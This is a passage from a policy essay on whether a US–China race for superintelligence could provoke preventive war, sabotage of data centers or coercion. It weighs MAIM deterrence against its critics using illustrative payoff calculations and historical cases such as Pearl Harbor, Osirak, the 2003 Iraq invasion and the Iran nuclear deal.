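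But a rival that expects a large shift will attack only if it also thinks that the attack would work and that it has no better response. A rival that fears a disarming strike can usually make its nuclear forces harder to destroy. Russia responded similarly when it worried about American missile defense, building new weapons rather than attacking the American program. Its concerns, along with the American withdrawal from the treaty limiting such defenses, seem to have contributed to Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances underwater. The comparison is only partly reassuring, since Russia had a very large arsenal and years to respond.

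False beliefs may be more dangerous once a crisis has begun. Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states "quick on the trigger". Fearon likewise thinks that mutual fear in a crisis is a greater danger than a planned first strike. Exaggerated beliefs about AI might therefore be more likely to turn a confrontation over Taiwan into a war than to cause an attack when there is no crisis.

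Chinese leaders have little public reason to think their window is closing. In October 2026, the state newspaper China Daily called the performance gap with American models the lowest on record and reported that a wider group of Chinese developers was matching DeepSeek's advances. Intelligence officials may privately disagree. A government that thinks it is catching up could also change its mind quickly. Rendall and colleagues consider preventive war especially likely if the leading state's AI is visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI rapidly builds a better one.

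### When racing need not risk war

*The Manhattan Trap* assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state that races under these conditions runs a significant risk of war unless the rival is unaware of what superintelligence could do, the leader can keep its progress secret, or the rival thinks it is likely enough to win the race itself. They do not think a leader can rely on any of these exceptions.

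If the rival is unaware, it is not racing, so the leader has lost its main reason to race. This argument is strong against a leader that races out of fear, but weaker against one that wants wealth or expects the rival to start racing later.

Secrecy would be difficult because foreign intelligence services can watch energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers. Partial secrecy is easier, but it could lead the rival to attack by mistake.

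A rival that expects to win the race has little reason to start a war. Katzke and Futerman object that a rival would expect to win only if the race were dangerously close, with both sides putting almost everything into building superintelligence. The leader would then have no spare time for safety, even though gaining that time is a common justification for getting ahead.

This exception is even weaker for a rival that has held back its own AI development, because its restraint has made racing a worse alternative to attacking. Suppose that winning the race is worth 10 to the rival, losing it is worth 0, and attacking is worth 4. A rival that has kept up has a 50 percent chance of winning, so racing is worth 5 and it races. If the same rival had delayed its largest data centers for two years while it waited for a treaty, its chance might be only 20 percent. Racing would then be worth 2, so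 it would attack.

This applies only to a rival that slowed down. A rival willing to accept restraint may have offered to stop but kept building until the leader agreed, in which case its offer did not slow it down. A rival that held back might also catch up through theft. Katzke and Futerman see a dilemma for the leader. If the rival can steal the leader's models, racing gains the leader little, but preventing theft gives the rival more reason to attack.

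The three exceptions do not cover a rival that understands the danger and expects to lose, but fears retaliation too much to attack. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that full-scale nuclear retaliation would threaten the rival about as much as the leader's superintelligence would. They think the rival might still attack if it believed it could keep the war limited. They cite a war game in which states that had fallen behind regularly entered direct military conflict, although the players did not face real retaliation. A nuclear-armed leader may therefore be able to race without being attacked even if none of the exceptions applies, but its safety would depend on the rival's fear of escalation.

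### Whether a large, quick lead would be safer

If the rival's window is dangerous, the leader might try to close it quickly. A large lead gained in a few months would leave the rival little time to attack, whereas a close race could keep both sides afraid for years. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the related argument in 2024 that a "healthy lead" would let the United States slow down when safety required it and then negotiate from strength. Rendall and colleagues object that he seems to assume China would not start a preventive war before the United States got that far.

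Sarah Kreps, in the same volume as Fearon's chapter, gives a different reason to move fast. She thinks the greatest danger is a long period when governments can't tell how far others have come, and that a quicker race could shorten it. But she assumes that governments can follow each other's progress through published tests and the size of training runs. A state that wanted to pull away before its rival could react would have good reason to hide both.

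A shorter window reduces the danger only if the rival does not become much more likely to attack while the window is open. The numbers in the table are illustrative.

| Path | Time in which the rival might attack | Yearly chance of attack in that time | Total chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close race | 5 years | 2% | 10% |
| Large lead that the rival sees early | 1 year | 20% | 20% |
| Large lead that the rival sees late | 3 months | 20% | 5% |
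| Mutual restraint | 5 years | 0.4% | 2% |

A quick lead is safer than a close race only if the rival notices it late. That could happen if the leap comes from a new algorithm, but it is less likely if the leader needs enormous new data centers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang raise this objection to a national project for superintelligence. A leader that announces it intends to pull away gives the rival even more warning.

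The claim also depends on the lead being decisive. If Fearon is right, the rival could still retaliate after the leader pulled ahead, so even a large lead would not make the leader safe, and the rival would have less reason to hurry. If Fearon is wrong and the lead would leave the rival helpless, the leader would be safe once it had that lead, but the rival would have its strongest reason to act before then.

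Katzke and Futerman argue that the rapid progress needed for a decisive advantage would also make superintelligence harder to control, since methods that work on one generation of AI might fail on a much stronger one. A close race also creates safety risks. Brundage notes that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allow the company to relax its safeguards if competitors do.

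A quick lead could still be the better choice for a leader whose rival was certain to race. But if the rival would accept restraint, the leader can avoid both a quick lead and a close race, which are each more dangerous in the table than mutual restraint.

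## Sabotage, strikes on data centers and coercion as choices for the rival

A rival that expects to lose its chance to act still needs a way to delay the leader without unacceptable losses of its own. In the simplified example, a lead of 0.8 cuts the rival's share of future value from 0.5 to 0.2, so the rival loses 0.3 of every unit. If the rival would forfeit no concessions by acting, sabotage that leaves it 0.1 worse off is worthwhile once it delays the leader for a third of a unit. A war that leaves it 1 worse off has to delay the leader for more than three units.

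Retaliation can greatly increase the rival's expected loss from sabotage. If the leader identifies the saboteur half the time and then imposes a loss of 0.4, the expected loss rises from 0.1 to 0.3, and the rival needs a full unit of delay to break even. Several small delays might add up to that, so it also matters whether the same action would work twice.

The delays in the table are rough judgments, because no state is publicly known to have attacked a leading AI project to stop it.

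| Action | Delay | Attribution | Likely response | Can the rival repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber sabotage | Days to months | Slow and uncertain | Sabotage in return, or military force if the damage is severe | Yes, but the leader repairs each weakness it discovers |
| Covert physical sabotage | Weeks to months at one site | Uncertain at first | Sanctions, expulsions, sabotage in return | A few times, until security improves |
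| Open strikes on data centers or power supply | Months or more at each site, less if the work can move | Immediate | Military retaliation, with some risk of nuclear war | Only by continuing a war |
| Threats over Taiwan, chips or minerals | Little at first, possibly years later on | Public from the start | Trade penalties, or war in the case of Taiwan | Yes, until the leader finds other suppliers |

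### Covert sabotage

Interfering with a training run would probably delay the leader only briefly, because developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. David Abecassis makes this point in *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Malicious software that destroyed chips would do more lasting harm, but it would have to work on different kinds of hardware run by different companies, and an owner who noticed it could turn off the power. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have.

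In tabletop exercises that Abecassis describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. Both projects slowed but continued, and Abecassis has not yet seen even physical strikes halt AI development in a game. The number of games is small, but they suggest that mutual sabotage may not help a rival that fears only the leader's dominance, because if each side delays the other by six months, the gap between them stays the same. A rival that fears superintelligence itself would still gain, because everyone would reach it later.

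Secrecy protects a saboteur only while the leader is unsure who carried out the sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, expect advanced AI to make attribution harder, since it could imitate another country's coding style. Physical damage may also have several possible culprits. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Beyond Misuse* describes two recent American cases, not yet proved in court. In one, a man carrying kerosene and a list of AI executives' home addresses allegedly threatened to burn down a building. In the other, someone fired 13 rounds into the home of an Indianapolis councilman who had supported a data center. Neither case involves preventive action by a state, but where such crimes happen, a foreign saboteur's attack could be mistaken for one of them, and the leader could blame its rival for a fire that a local extremist started.

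### Open strikes and the attacks of 2026

Two wars have shown how vulnerable data centers are to open attack. In March 2026, Iran damaged two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and another in Bahrain during its war with the United States and Israel. In October, Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centers belonging to the Russian internet company Yandex, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centers. Connor Martin explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* that data centers are large, fixed in place and slow to replace.

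The Gulf attacks did more lasting harm to the buildings than to the work done in them. In September, Amazon's services in the region were still disrupted, and the company concluded that it could not recover data stored only at some of the damaged sites. But most customers had resumed their work elsewhere, using backups or copies. An AI developer with several large data centers might also be able to move its training, but it would have to take chips from other work.

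How long a strike delays an AI project depends on how easily the owner can get more chips. Yandex's three supercomputers run on American-designed Nvidia A100s, which Martin expects Russia to have great difficulty replacing. An American company could replace its losses more easily because no one is trying to stop it from buying Nvidia's products.

Russia's sites are also small by the standards of new AI projects. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* reports that drones struck a 63-megawatt campus twice in two days and that several parts of it lost service. Stargate UAE, an AI data center that OpenAI and its partners are building in Abu Dhabi, will have 1,000 megawatts when complete.

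None of these attacks was a preventive strike on an AI project. Ukraine was retaliating, and Martin expects almost no effect on the global AI race, since Russia is years behind. Iran was responding to American and Israeli air strikes. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) connects the choice of targets to the US military's use of Gulf data centers. The attackers were already at war, whereas a Chinese strike on an American data center might start one. The attacks are good evidence that a state can damage a data center and that repairs are slow, but they are little evidence of whether a state at peace would take the risk.

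### Threats over Taiwan, chips and minerals

A rival that can't safely hit the leader's data centers could threaten something else the leader needs. For example, China might threaten to blockade Taiwan unless the United States accepted limits on AI. A blockade would endanger the supply of new chips, but the chips already in American data centers would keep working. It might therefore prevent a breakthrough if it began two years beforehand, but would do little if it began only two months beforehand. China would also lose Taiwanese chips and trade, and it would risk war with the United States.

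Hendrycks and Khoja say the supply chains for the best AI hardware are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. The clearest recent example of such pressure is China's controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets. China refines more than 90 percent of the world's supply. Since April 2025, its exporters have needed a license for each sale of seven of these metals. In October 2025, China announced much broader controls, which also covered some products that foreign companies make with Chinese rare earths. After trade talks with Washington, it suspended the October controls for a year. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) reports that Beijing has extended this suspension by two months but kept the April license requirement.

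The short extension keeps up the pressure while the two governments negotiate a broader trade deal, as Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026) describes. Later in November, China also extended its suspension of some limits on sales of critical minerals to the United States until January 27 (Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026)). The controls show that China can put pressure on the United States without using force and can ease that pressure in return for something it wants, an offer a rival can't make with a data center it has already destroyed. Because trade is the main subject of these talks, the controls don't show that China is trying to stop American AI.

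The threat becomes weaker as its target finds other suppliers. At a summit in Washington in June, the United States and its partners in a group called Pax Silica discussed how to strengthen AI supply chains. In *Can the US and its allies break China's grip on rare earths* (Seth, 2026), a senior US official called for a strategy covering the whole chain to reduce dependence on China. If this works, China will also have limited time to use economic pressure. A rival that has lost its milder options may then see sabotage as the only one left.

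### What MAIM predicts and recommends

MAIM is both a prediction about what states will do and a recommendation about what they should do. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict that the prospect of sabotage will deter states from bidding for AI dominance, whether their rivals fear being dominated or fear that the bidder will lose control of its AI. The Time essay on MAIM predicts that this deterrence will become normal as governments recognize the danger.

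Hendrycks and Khoja recommend keeping AI projects vulnerable to sabotage while making mistakes and uncontrolled escalation less likely. States would tell each other which projects they could not tolerate. They would respond in steps, from covert sabotage to open attacks, to give the other side a chance to stop. They would also build data centers far from cities, allow inspections, and avoid protecting their projects in ways that others might see as a drastic escalation. Hendrycks and Khoja hope this will give states some years to agree on something more stable.

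Mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked, deters by threatening retaliation. Under MAIM, a state instead acts before its rival's project succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja call this preemption, but most of it would be preventive, because an attack need not be imminent. Mazarr objects that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear peace, which depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first.

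Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that helped nuclear deterrence work. They think MAIM clearly fails four, because it lacks clear red lines, visible threats, reliable attribution and a shared understanding of the rules. They are unsure about the other three: whether the ability to retaliate would survive an attack, whether retaliation would succeed, and whether states can keep control of their weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM needs neither retaliation nor attribution, since a project can fail even if nobody knows who sabotaged it. This answers part of the criticism, but a state still has to know when to act, and its rival has to know in advance what would provoke it.

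### Where to draw the line

AI improves in small steps, unlike a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable. Wildeford and Delaney warn of "salami slicing", in which a leader moves toward superintelligence so gradually that no single step seems to justify an attack. Hendrycks proposes a red line at thousands of AI systems doing AI research without human help, but Abecassis thinks this would leave very little time to respond. The models that do such research would also be useful for ordinary programming, and even their developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do or how much it will improve after training.

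Abecassis also finds the plan for inspections circular. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. But if a state needs inspections to know whether its rival has crossed the line, it can't credibly threaten to respond to a crossing until it has inspections. It could threaten other targets until the rival let inspectors in, but the rival would probably treat that as blackmail.

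Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without an exact threshold. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. States could also clarify their limits through talks and, if those failed, through mild sabotage as a warning.

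The comparison with the power grid is only partly convincing, because everyone would notice a grid failure, while AI can take over research gradually. Amodei said in September that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and no government is publicly known to have responded with sabotage. A vague threat is also less likely to deter a leader that isn't sure it is doing anything forbidden. Abecassis would rather draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centers. Outsiders could check this more easily, although it would delay some of AI's benefits. Such a line is close to the cap that a rival willing to accept restraint would have offered from the start.

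### Whether the threat would deter

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr raised another difficulty in an earlier RAND essay. A leader that gives in to the threat loses its project, and it would lose little more by going ahead and being sabotaged, so it may as well try.

In the simplified example, the leader gets 5 under mutual restraint. If it builds a lead of 0.8 without offering concessions, it gets 7.7 minus a building cost of 0.5. Suppose successful sabotage ends the project and leaves the two sides equal. The leader then gives up 0.5 for a chance to gain 2.7, so it builds unless sabotage has more than an 81 percent chance of success. If sabotage only delays the leader by two units, building is still worth 6.6, even if every attempt succeeds.

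Abecassis explains this by distinguishing denial from punishment. Denial means making the leader expect its project to fail, and punishment means making it regret trying even if the project succeeds. Sabotage that only delays a project is weak denial. To deter a determined leader, the rival would also have to threaten punishment, perhaps by attacking targets unrelated to AI. In the example, the rival would have to add a loss of more than 1.6 to the two-unit delay. Each addition strengthens the threat but also makes a wider war more likely.

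Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also doubt that either the United States or China could do enough damage. As Mazarr restates the argument, neither could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This is a strong objection to a plan to stop all of a country's AI development, but it is weaker if only a few sites can train the most advanced models, because the rival would then need to hit far fewer targets.

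Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM could be useful even if it did not stop a determined leader. The threat of sabotage might persuade the leader to avoid the most provocative methods, such as fully automated research, and protecting its data centers would take money it could have spent on AI. If the leader still refused talks and inspections, others would learn more about its intentions. These benefits are real but smaller than the original promise that no state would dare to seek dominance.

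The rival may also have reason to sabotage a project even if the threat of sabotage fails to deter the leader. Hendrycks and Khoja could therefore be wrong that MAIM would make AI competition stable but right that states will attack each other's projects.

### Hardening and dispersal

Wildeford and Delaney suggest that a leader might make sabotage less effective by training AI across scattered data centers or building underground. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that protecting a project against every kind of sabotage would take significant time and effort and make the project less competitive.

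The critics expect hardening, and some of them recommend it. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China pledge not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States also hide, disperse and defend its AI infrastructure so that nobody could gain by striking first. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favor making the AI industry more resilient over trying to win the race or restrict it. Hendrycks and Khoja want nearly the opposite, since their plan depends on each side's project remaining visible and vulnerable.

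Which side is right depends mainly on how quickly AI shifts power. Mazarr expects thousands of small advances, unevenly spread, none of which lets one country dominate. In that case, protecting a data center would alarm a rival no more than protecting a power station. But if automated research could give the leader a decisive strategic advantage within a year, protecting data centers would take away the rival's last means of stopping the leader.

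The period before the leader finishes protecting itself against sabotage may be the most dangerous. Suppose attempting sabotage lowers the rival's payoff by 0.3, including expected retaliation, and success would hold the leader back three units, which is worth 0.9 to the rival. With an 80 percent chance of success, the attempt is worth 0.72 − 0.3 = 0.42. Once the leader has cut that chance to 20 percent, it is worth 0.18 − 0.3 = −0.12. A rival that would have waited another year for better intelligence therefore has a reason to act before the protection is finished.

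Mazarr's pledges might calm the rival during this period, but a worried rival is unlikely to trust them. Even if the leader pledged not to attack the rival's AI industry, the rival would still not know what the leader planned to do with its own superintelligence.

Leaders have ordinary reasons to protect data centers, too. According to the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026), more than half of US government agencies are adopting AI agents, which act without step-by-step human direction. A government that depends on such systems for logistics and emergency services will want them to survive an attack. Its rival may be unable to tell whether it is protecting data centers for this reason or preparing to seek dominance.

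### Escalation between nuclear powers

The leader may respond to sabotage with much greater force. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and they expect a missile strike on a data center to be even more dangerous. Most people also consider training AI normal and bombing data centers outrageous. China's leaders might therefore accept the risk of American domination rather than risk nuclear war.

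The rival would accept more risk for a longer delay. Suppose nuclear war is a loss of 20, twice the value of everything in dispute. An open strike that delays the leader by two units of time saves the rival 0.6, so it is not worthwhile if it raises the chance of nuclear war by more than 3 percentage points. Sabotage that delays the leader by a quarter of a unit saves only 0.075, which lowers the limit to about 0.4 percentage points. Covert action is therefore attractive only if the rival is very confident that it will stay limited.

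That confidence may be misplaced, because many data centers are used for more than training AI. The strikes on Yandex interrupted Russians' email, payments and navigation. An attacker that wanted only to delay an AI project could accidentally disrupt banks or hospitals, and the leader might see this as an attack on its whole society. Placing AI training in separate, specialized buildings would reduce this danger, but it would also show the rival what to hit. That exposure is acceptable under MAIM, but not to a leader that wants to be safe from attack.

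Mazarr quotes the earlier RAND essay's warning of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other anxiously and may strike by mistake. Hendrycks and Khoja blame such dangers on AI races in general. They consider a bid for total dominance coercive and sabotage in response to it a form of self-defense. They also expect sabotage to become more acceptable as governments come to understand superintelligence.

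But the leading state may not accept a rival's claim of self-defense, and a gradual response keeps a conflict limited only if both sides understand each step the same way. Arnold doubts that states can observe each other's AI well, and poor observation would make that shared understanding harder to reach.

Failed sabotage might be more dangerous than successful sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. An unneeded lead could therefore alarm several states at once. The leader might deter China and still face a threat from Russia, which has a large nuclear arsenal and much less chance of catching up.

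### How the leader might respond to the threat

A rival willing to accept mutual restraint can make a threat that is easier to give in to, because it can offer to stop too. Suppose sabotage has a 90 percent chance of success. Building a lead is then worth 5 + 0.27 − 0.5 = 4.77 to the leader, which is less than the 5 it would get under mutual restraint, so it accepts a cap. If the rival instead demands that the leader stop while the rival goes on to gain a lead of the same size, stopping is worth only 2.3 to the leader, so it builds despite the same threat of sabotage.

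The best argument that sabotage could lead back to restraint comes from Hendrycks and Khoja. They argue that states are unlikely to accept limits unless they can detect and stop violations, and that the ability to sabotage a secret project provides part of that assurance.

But the leader may find a cap it once refused harder to accept under threat. Wildeford and Delaney point out that opponents at home could call an agreement a sign of weakness or a surrender to blackmail. If the leader's government counts this as a loss of only 0.3, the cap is worth 4.7, and building is again the better choice. Before the threat, the leader could have accepted the same cap without this loss.

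Protection can have the same effect. If the leader spends another 0.5 to reduce the chance of successful sabotage from 90 to 40 percent, building is worth 5 + 1.62 − 1 = 5.62. The threat of sabotage then leads the leader to keep racing with better protection, and it would lead to restraint only if protection were expensive or worked badly.

The UAE's response to Iran is a real case of a state choosing protection. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that threatened Stargate UAE, the first phase of a planned 5,000-megawatt campus, and showed its location on a map. The UAE will probably spread the rest of the project over several sites, according to a Reuters report in the Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Officials are also considering air defenses, underground buildings and sites inside mountains, but they expect construction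 of the first phase to continue. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was going as planned.

TechSpot's *After Iran threatens to attack US data centers abroad* (2026) reports that Iran's security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, recently named AI data centers in the region as possible targets if fighting with the United States resumes. But Iran was trying to deter further attacks, not to prevent an AI lead, and it never offered to limit its own AI in return. The case shows that a government may protect a valuable project instead of giving it up, but not how the same government would have responded to an offer of equal limits.

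Wildeford and Delaney describe a more aggressive option, in which the United States protects its AI, hides its progress and commits in advance to massive retaliation for any sabotage. They call this risky but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear rules. But hiding progress makes mistaken attacks more likely, as the earlier example of detection rates showed. If a rival can't see the project, can't easily damage it and has already had its offer of limits refused, it has few peaceful ways left to protect itself.

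Mazarr notes that a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked it could then prevent the attack. The threat of sabotage might therefore make the leader hurry, to shorten the time it is vulnerable, and a rival that notices this has a reason to act sooner.

Even if a leader protects its data centers completely, its rival could still threaten Taiwan, shipping or the supply of minerals, where the leader is easier to hurt. These threats can do little to stop an AI project that already has its chips, so the rival would have to rely on punishing the leader. A dispute over a few data centers could then become a confrontation over Taiwan.

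## What past preventive attacks and current estimates suggest

States that feared a rival's decisive advantage have started preventive wars, as Rendall and colleagues observe, but governments have also let very large power shifts happen. The cases below bear on different premises of the argument. Japan in 1941 helps show whether a weaker state will attack a stronger one before its opportunity passes, and the early nuclear age helps show whether a large power shift is enough to cause an attack. Israel's strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor concerns how much time an attack gains, the 2003 invasion of Iraq concerns mistaken attacks, and Iran concerns what can happen after one side abandons agreed limits.

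### Japan in 1941

Japan attacked Pearl Harbor although the American economy was several times the size of its own. In July 1940 Congress had approved a program to enlarge the US fleet by about 70 percent. Japanese naval planners estimated that their navy had roughly 70 percent of American strength in late 1941 and would have only 30 percent by 1944. In the summer of 1941 the United States froze Japanese assets, which cut off most of Japan's oil. Japan had fuel for perhaps two years, so its government could fight soon, give up its conquests in China, or wait until it could no longer fight.

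Japanese leaders, who did not expect to conquer the United States, hoped to seize Southeast Asia's oil, build a ring of island defenses and hold out until Americans tired of the war. Their decision to attack suggests that a government may accept poor odds if it thinks its odds will soon be worse. A rival in AI might similarly gamble on sabotage that would probably fail.

Japan, however, was not a rival that would accept restraint. In 1934 it gave notice that it would leave the system of naval limits that began with the Washington treaty, and the limits lapsed two years later, before most of the American build-up. The United States therefore had good reasons to build, and Japan still attacked. This fits the earlier point that a rival has just as much to fear from a lead the leader needs as from one it doesn't.

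The oil embargo makes Japan's attack a less clear example of a preventive attack, because Japan faced an immediate shortage as well as a long decline. American export controls on chips are similar to the embargo, except that an AI company that can't buy new chips can keep using its old ones, while a fleet uses up its oil. Neither Japan nor the United States had nuclear weapons, so Japan's leaders could imagine a limited war ending in a settlement.

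### Large shifts without an attack

The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Stalin's government had good reason to fear this lead, but it did not attack. It had no good way to reach American weapons plants, and it expected to catch up, which it did with the help of spies. In the meantime, its army could threaten Western Europe. The American lead was also not decisive, since the United States had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948.

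The United States also had a temporary advantage, its nuclear monopoly. A few officers and public figures wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had nuclear weapons, or while it had only a few. President Harry Truman refused. In 1950 a major policy review, NSC-68, advised against preventive war, partly because many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant and partly because bombing alone probably would not make the Soviets surrender.

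A decade later, President John F. Kennedy seriously considered using force to stop China's nuclear program, as Fuhrmann recounts in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. His advisers discussed tactical nuclear weapons and a plan to send Taiwanese saboteurs to the mainland. American officials decided against an attack, partly because they thought the military costs would be too high, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. Five years later, during a border crisis, the Soviet Union seriously considered striking Chinese nuclear facilities even though China by then had nuclear weapons, but it did not attack either.

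These governments were hostile to each other and could see the shift coming. In each case, the prospect of a large shift led officials to discuss an attack but not to order one. This is only partly encouraging for AI, because China could not dominate the United States or the Soviet Union with a handful of bombs, and a decisive strategic advantage would be a greater threat.

Some governments also came close to attacking but did not. According to Fuhrmann, Indian Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s, and India called it off at the last minute. In 1994 the United States was ready to risk war over North Korea's nuclear program. The Agreed Framework, a deal to limit the program, ended that crisis for a time. The deal is evidence that limits can remove an immediate reason to attack, but not that they will last, since North Korea tested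 a bomb in 2006.

### Which nuclear programs states attack

Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps compiled a dataset of cases from 1941 to 2000 in which states attacked, or considered attacking, another country's nuclear program. In a chapter that also covers later cases, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on the nuclear facilities or materials of states without nuclear weapons. Most took place during wars that had already begun for other reasons. For example, Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished power plant at Bushehr in the 1980s as part of a campaign against Iranian industry. Outside such wars, states have bombed nuclear facilities only a handful of times.

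The strongest predictors of an attack are whether the attacker has already fought the program's owner and whether the owner's government is authoritarian. Each makes an attack considerably more likely. Israel, which had fought Iraq in 1948 and 1973, attacked Iraq's program but not Algeria's, although Algeria may also have wanted a bomb. Every attacked state that lacked nuclear weapons was undemocratic, even though several democracies, including Australia and India, considered building a bomb or built one. Fuhrmann argues that this is because other governments expect legislatures and courts to restrain a democracy.

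Would-be attackers also consider whether a strike would succeed and what consequences they would face. Iraq and Syria each had a single main facility when Israel attacked, which made success much easier. India held back from attacking Kahuta partly because its officials expected international condemnation.

A Chinese attack on American AI would fit this pattern only partly. The two countries fought each other in Korea, but the United States is a democracy with many large data centers. An American attack on Chinese AI would fit better, since China has an authoritarian government. Chinese officials might not find American elections reassuring, though, because an election can also bring a more hostile president to power.

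Private ownership would probably give a data center little protection. Osirak and Bushehr were both attacked even though they were officially civilian. Osirak was also under the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the United Nations.

### Whether an attack gains time

France supplied Iraq with the Osirak reactor for peaceful purposes. Iran damaged it slightly in September 1980, and Israel destroyed it in June 1981. Israeli Prime Minister Menachem Begin argued that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have made "three, four, five bombs". For years many people cited the Israeli raid as proof that a single well-aimed strike can stop a nuclear program.

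Later evidence makes the raid look much less successful. Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, concludes that the attack triggered a secret weapons program where none had existed. It also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route to the bomb. Despite this setback and great inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability ten years later. The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War* adds that Iraq's nuclear program was drifting before the strike and that Osirak was poorly designed for making weapons.

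Whether Israel gained time depends on what Iraq would have done without the strike. If Saddam would have continued without committing to weapons, the strike brought an Iraqi bomb closer, but if he would have turned to weapons within a few years anyway, the harder route to a bomb may have delayed him. The program ended only after Iraq invaded Kuwait and lost the 1991 war, events Israel could not have foreseen when it attacked.

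An attack on an AI project could backfire in a similar way. If private companies were building AI mainly for profit and their government had no settled plan to seek dominance, an attack might lead the government to take over their work, hide it and fund much more of it. But a leader that was already racing as fast as it could would have less room to increase its effort than Iraq did. An attack is therefore most likely to backfire when the leader has not yet decided to seek dominance, and the rival may be unable to tell whether it has.

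Some attacks have worked better. In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was building at al Kibar with North Korean help. Syria bulldozed the ruins and never rebuilt the reactor, and few governments condemned the attack. Syria had depended on foreign help and a single site. Attackers have usually gained less against more capable targets. During World War II, the Allies believed that Germany's nuclear program depended on a heavy water plant in Norway. In November 1943 their bombers dropped hundreds of bombs on the plant and set back production by a few months.

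*Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, published in International Security, argues that attacks may halt a program temporarily, but a country with advanced nuclear capabilities may respond by intensifying its work and moving it underground, while the attacker has a false sense of security. A leading AI power resembles such a country because its engineers would survive the loss of a building and already know how to train the next model.

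### Attacking a state that was not building

The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003, saying that it had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. An American-led search team later found no significant stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991. Debs and Monteiro use their model of attacks made without proof to analyze the invasion.

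American officials had made the opposite mistake before. Fuhrmann notes that some Iraqi nuclear facilities escaped the bombing of 1991 partly because the United States did not know they existed or where they were. After missing one hidden program, officials readily believed there was another. A rival that had been surprised by an AI breakthrough might likewise be too quick to believe that another was coming.

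The invasion also shows how inspections can fail to reassure. Iraq let inspectors return in November 2002, and shortly before the invasion they told the UN Security Council they had found no sign of revived nuclear work. But Iraq had deceived inspectors before, and Washington gave their report little weight. If the leader in AI signed a cap and its rival caught it cheating once, later inspections might do little to calm the rival, even if they found nothing.

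Honest error alone does not explain the 2003 invasion of Iraq, because some members of the Bush administration had wanted to remove Saddam Hussein for years, and for reasons besides fear of his weapons. A government that already wants a confrontation may use uncertain intelligence about AI as a justification.

### Iran

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its nuclear program. It would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, far below the roughly 90 percent that weapons need. It would also keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium and accept close inspection. In return, the other countries lifted many of their sanctions. The Obama administration estimated that under these limits Iran would need about a year to make enough material for one bomb, instead of two or three months.

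President Trump left the deal in 2018 and restored American sanctions, although IAEA inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits. Trump objected that the limits would expire and did not cover Iran's missiles. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later and by 2021 was enriching uranium to 60 percent. Talks to restore the deal failed. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States joined the attack.

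Of these cases, this one is the closest to a state giving up limits that its opponent was keeping. After the United States left the deal, Iran moved much closer to a bomb, which gave Israel and the United States a stronger reason to attack. But here the stronger side abandoned the limits and later attacked, whereas in the argument about an unneeded AI lead, the weaker side would attack.

The deal might not have prevented the war even if it had survived. Some of its limits would have begun to expire in late 2025, Israel's government had always opposed it, and Israel and Iran had exchanged direct attacks in 2024. Israeli strikes that year had also weakened Iran's air defenses, giving Israel an opportunity that might not last. The collapse of the deal probably made an attack more likely, but nobody can say by how much.

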